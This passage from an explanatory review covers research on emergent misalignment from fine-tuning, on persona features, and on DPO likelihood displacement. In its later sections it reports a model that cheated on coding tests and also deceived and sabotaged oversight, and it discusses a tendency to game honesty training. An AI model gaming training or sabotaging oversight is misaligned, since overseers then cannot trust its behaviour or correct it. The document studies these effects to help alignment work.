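Minegishi and colleagues point out that similarity and misalignment do decrease together within the Gemma family, but that comparison includes only three models, which also differ in size. If we subtract the secure-code counts, the 9B model has a slightly larger increase than the 2B model (47 versus 41) despite its lower similarity. With bad advice, the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model in all three subjects.

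The Llama autoencoder has twice as many features as the Gemma ones and a different activation function, which might explain Llama's position. If so, the measure can't rank models from different families. Minegishi and colleagues also chose the smallest autoencoders available, and *Feature Hedging* suggests that smaller autoencoders mix features more.

Features that appear in both the insecure-code list and the toxic list could also inflate the average similarity, because each would count as a similarity of 1 and the paper doesn't mention removing them. If 17 of the 100 features appeared in both lists and all the others were unrelated, the average would be about 0.21, roughly the value for Gemma-2 2B. The model would then be using some of the same features for both kinds of text, rather than storing different features in overlapping directions.

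Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma-2 2B during fine-tuning. On the test questions, which contain no code, the model's hidden vectors quickly became more similar to the insecure-code and toxic features, while their similarity to secure-code features stayed flat or fell. Misaligned answers became more frequent over the same period. This comes closest to measuring spillover because it tracks readouts on prompts unlike the training data. But features can also rise together because they share an earlier cause. A stronger test would be to predict the change in every feature from its overlap with the target, including the features that should fall, and compare the predictions with the measured changes.

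### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues tried to reduce misalignment by removing training examples. They mixed secure and insecure code, then removed the half of the examples whose hidden vectors were most similar to the toxic features. The table shows the results for Gemma-2 2B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case insecure code.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity |
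|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter cut misaligned answers by 34.5%, far more than random removal did, but it beat the judge by only two answers. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the number of misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53.

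The filtered count of 57 is almost the same as the 56 after training on secure code alone, so the filter may have worked by removing mostly insecure examples. The perplexity figures are evidence against this, because a model that had seen little insecure code should predict it worse than one trained on a random half, and the filtered model predicted it slightly better. Either way, the filter measures how much of the toxic direction each example's hidden vector contains. It doesn't change the overlap between the insecure-code and toxic features, so its success doesn't show that this overlap causes misalignment.

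Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as "primarily correlational". They say a causal test would involve moving the features closer together or farther apart and checking whether misalignment changes.

### Adding the input overlap

Separate evidence supports the missing input factor. Li and colleagues, whose distance measure predicted which prompts would draw harmful answers, tested 822 prompts in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, distance had almost no relationship with harmfulness (an average rank correlation of −0.07, compared with −0.73 afterwards), so the pattern came from training and not from the prompts alone.

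The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 similar prompts, which removes noise, and reported the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, so they left more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem.

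They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as a coding exercise. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. An account based only on the overlap between "bad advice" and "toxic" doesn't predict such a large effect. The reduction is less surprising if the input overlap matters, because the test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code.

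Reddy and colleagues tested both factors together by scoring pairs of texts. They multiplied the input overlap by the output overlap in each layer and added up the products, following the formula for one gradient step. If overlaps in the original model cause emergent misalignment, then when each type of code is compared with the harmful answers, insecure code should score higher than secure code even before fine-tuning. It scored higher in only 55.2% of random pairs for Qwen and 43.1% for Mistral, compared with 50% by chance. Mistral's figure was 86.5% after fine-tuning.

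In Mistral, then, the first gradient step did not predict the effect of training. The coupling may develop as the weights change, or the test may have missed it. Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of each network, while Minegishi and colleagues found the highest similarities in early layers. The result also depends on which harmful answers are used. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed answers from Mistral instead of its own, its figure fell from 60.4% to 24.7%.

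The same score was more useful for general safety. Reddy and colleagues took 939,343 instruction-following examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. They calculated the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained on insecure code. Training on the remaining data reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 47.7% to 37% for a larger Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a language-model judge rated least safe changed these rates by at most two percentage points. Because the experiment changed the training data, it gives better evidence than a correlation would that similar gradients affect behaviour. It doesn't show whether the gradients are similar because features overlap in superposition or because the examples have something in common.

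### A persona that fits the training data

A rival explanation is that training strengthens harmful features because they help the model fit the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's GPT-4o with an autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then tested the 1,000 features whose activity rose most by adding their directions to the model's hidden vectors.

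One feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Bad advice is more likely to come from some of these characters than from others. Strengthening such a character therefore makes the training answers more probable and lowers the loss, but also brings in the rest of the character's behaviour. In this account, the character has its own error signal and would get stronger even if it were orthogonal to every feature of insecure code.

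Adding or subtracting the persona's direction can't distinguish the two explanations, since under both, toxic features get stronger and cause the behaviour. The explanations differ in how the hidden vector should move. We can split the persona's direction into a part in the span of the target features and a part perpendicular to that span. Pure spillover moves the hidden vector only within the span, so the reading along the perpendicular part should stay the same. If the persona helps fit the data, that reading should also rise.

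*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes "persona vectors", which are directions for traits that researchers can extract from a written description. Adding such a vector during fine-tuning prevents the unwanted trait from developing, because the model no longer has to move along that direction to fit the data. We should expect this if the trait lowers the training loss. If the trait rises only through spillover from the target, most of the pressure to strengthen the target would remain, and the spillover would continue. The evidence is only suggestive, because a persona vector that overlaps with the target also supplies part of the target's activation, which reduces the pressure to strengthen it.

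Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a single persona. In Olmo, the directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers had a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the model trained on bad medical advice and the one trained on bad financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical model and the one trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, its harmfulness no longer depended on distance from the training data.

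Several personas would fit these results better than one. Wang and colleagues found ten features that control misalignment, many of them related to sarcasm, and each dataset activated a different mixture of them. The fine-tuned models may still share some of the components that produce misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how strongly they were linked to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

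Training also weakens some features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject, and selected falling features related to refusal, safety guidance and empathy. Minegishi and colleagues' similarity measure uses only the highest values, so it can't detect spillover through negative overlaps.

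Counts of misaligned answers can mislead in other ways. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. They also found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment from insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery in a Qwen model after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good advice was much longer than the bad, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the lengths. A sudden change in behaviour may therefore reflect the style of the new data as well as a change in harmful features.

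### Preference training, where the directions are known

A language model's last matrix has a row W_z for every token z, and the token's score is W_z·h, where h is the hidden vector. These rows are the exact directions in h that determine the scores, so researchers don't need an autoencoder to find them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the rows to explain a side effect of preference training.

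Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, increasing the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. If each response is a single token, the difference between their log probabilities is (W_preferred − W_other)·h, because the term that makes probabilities add up to 1 cancels. A gradient step therefore moves h along W_preferred − W_other, and the score of any other token z changes in proportion to

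W_z·(W_preferred − W_other)

When a model is trained to prefer one token to another, the change in any token's score depends on how much its direction overlaps with the difference between those two tokens' directions. This difference can point in a quite different direction from the preferred token's. For example, suppose "No" has the direction (1, 0), "Never" (0.8, −0.6) and "Yes" (0, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (0.2, 0.6). If the step size is 0.1, the score of "No" rises by 0.02 and that of "Yes" by 0.06, even though "Yes" is orthogonal to "No".

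"No" can even become less likely. If the model gives "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, the average score, weighted by probability, rises by 0.028. A token's probability falls when its score rises by less than this average, so "No" loses probability despite being the preferred answer. (This example keeps the token directions fixed. Real training also changes them, which helps "No".)

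Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and observed it when training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained probability.

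Longer responses bring back the input overlap, because the hidden vectors are the inputs to the last matrix. If H₊ is the sum of the hidden vectors for the preferred response and H₋ is the sum for the other, the analysis predicts more displacement when

H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

is larger. Razin and colleagues tested this score on two general preference datasets. They ranked examples by the score and trained three models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores always lost more probability on their preferred responses. Counting differences in the text didn't predict the losses, and neither did comparing only the last hidden vectors.

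They then trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. Rao and colleagues mention a related finding by Ren and Sutherland, the "squeezing effect", in which long DPO training makes even the desired responses less likely.

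This supports the geometric account more strongly than the work on emergent misalignment does. The output directions are exact, the formula predicts which tokens will gain, and choosing data by the predicted effect changes the result. However, the theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, so it doesn't cover how earlier layers couple different prompts. Part of the displacement comes from normalization, which the toy model lacks.

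### Large connections that don't help

Even a correctly measured overlap may have little effect on what a model does. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, that each entry in the table of overlaps G = WᵀW is also the strength of the connection from an input feature to an output feature. The toy model only needs to copy each feature to itself, so the connections between different features are by-products of crowding. Olah and colleagues call connections that don't reduce the loss "interference weights".

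In that simple case, the useful connections are larger than the others. Olah and colleagues, who describe the work as very preliminary, also train a model with 16 hidden dimensions to imitate a more complicated set of connections among 128 features. The useful and useless connections then overlap in size, so no cutoff can separate them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. They multiplied its matrices together to get about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "IN" comes before "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it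 affects the output.

They measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions and whether removing it raises the loss (a helpful connection) or lowers it (a harmful one). There were helpful and harmful connections of every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with the original model's training loss of about 3.3. The great majority of the connections with the greatest effect were helpful, and the top helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

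Cosine similarity alone is a poor way to rank the features at risk of spillover. The connection with the highest similarity may be one that other parts of the model reliably outweigh. But a connection that has little effect on ordinary text could matter more after fine-tuning, if training strengthens it or weakens whatever was outweighing it. Turner and colleagues studied a finished model, so their results don't show how often this happens. A "helpful" connection is only one that improves predictions of the training text, which includes text that nobody would want a model to imitate.

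### Strengthening one disposition

Developers may want to strengthen a disposition such as honesty, which has to show in many situations, but a single direction may not capture it. Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. If misalignment has several parts that can change independently, honesty may too.

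Suppose honesty is a weighted sum of feature directions, Σ a_k d_k, and a rival disposition is another, Σ b_l d_l. Their overlap is

Σ_k Σ_l a_k b_l (d_k·d_l)

The terms can cancel. Suppose honesty consists of "admits mistakes" and "states facts plainly", weighted equally, with overlaps of +0.3 and −0.3 with the rival. The total is zero, so honesty and the rival look unrelated. But training on examples of admitting mistakes would strengthen the rival and training on plain statements of fact would weaken it, so the spillover depends on which part of honesty the training data show.

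Suppose the rival is a tendency to game training, meaning that the model gives whatever answer it expects to score well. Honesty training can strengthen or weaken this tendency, depending on the signs of both the input overlap and the output overlap. With an output overlap of −0.4 and an input overlap of +0.5, the rival falls by 0.2 units. If both overlaps are negative, it rises. The input overlap may usually be positive. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the dot products between the hidden vectors of different responses were positive in Llama-3-8B. If that also holds across prompts and in earlier layers, the rival would usually rise when the output overlap is positive and fall when it is negative.

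A positive overlap may also reflect shared meaning. Honesty and admitting mistakes are related, so developers would probably want training on one to strengthen the other. Removing that overlap could keep honesty from extending to new situations, whereas overlap caused by crowding has no such benefit. Comparing separately trained models might help distinguish the two. Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starts and found that useful connections matched between them, while interference weights didn't. Overlap that appears in only one model is more likely to come from crowding.

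In practice, interference can be hard to distinguish from the effect of a shared feature. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, although it wasn't broadly misaligned. Interference between crowded directions could have produced this pattern, but cheating on a test is itself a form of deception, so a shared feature would explain it just as well.

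Training can also strengthen a competing feature whose direction doesn't overlap with the intended one's. For example, a model that games honesty training will give honest answers because they score well. The tendency to game training then helps produce the rewarded answers, so the gradient can strengthen it directly, even if its direction is orthogonal to the honesty direction. To prevent this, developers would need examples where the honest answer differs from the high-scoring one, and a reliable way to reward the honest answer.

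In preference training, developers also choose which answers to compare. If both answers in a pair are fairly honest, they may differ more in tone or length than in honesty, and the update will follow that difference. Pairing a clearly honest answer with a clearly dishonest one of similar length and style gives an update direction closer to the intended one. Developers can then check the result by measuring the features for honesty and for alternatives such as tone and length, before and after training, on prompts unlike the training examples.
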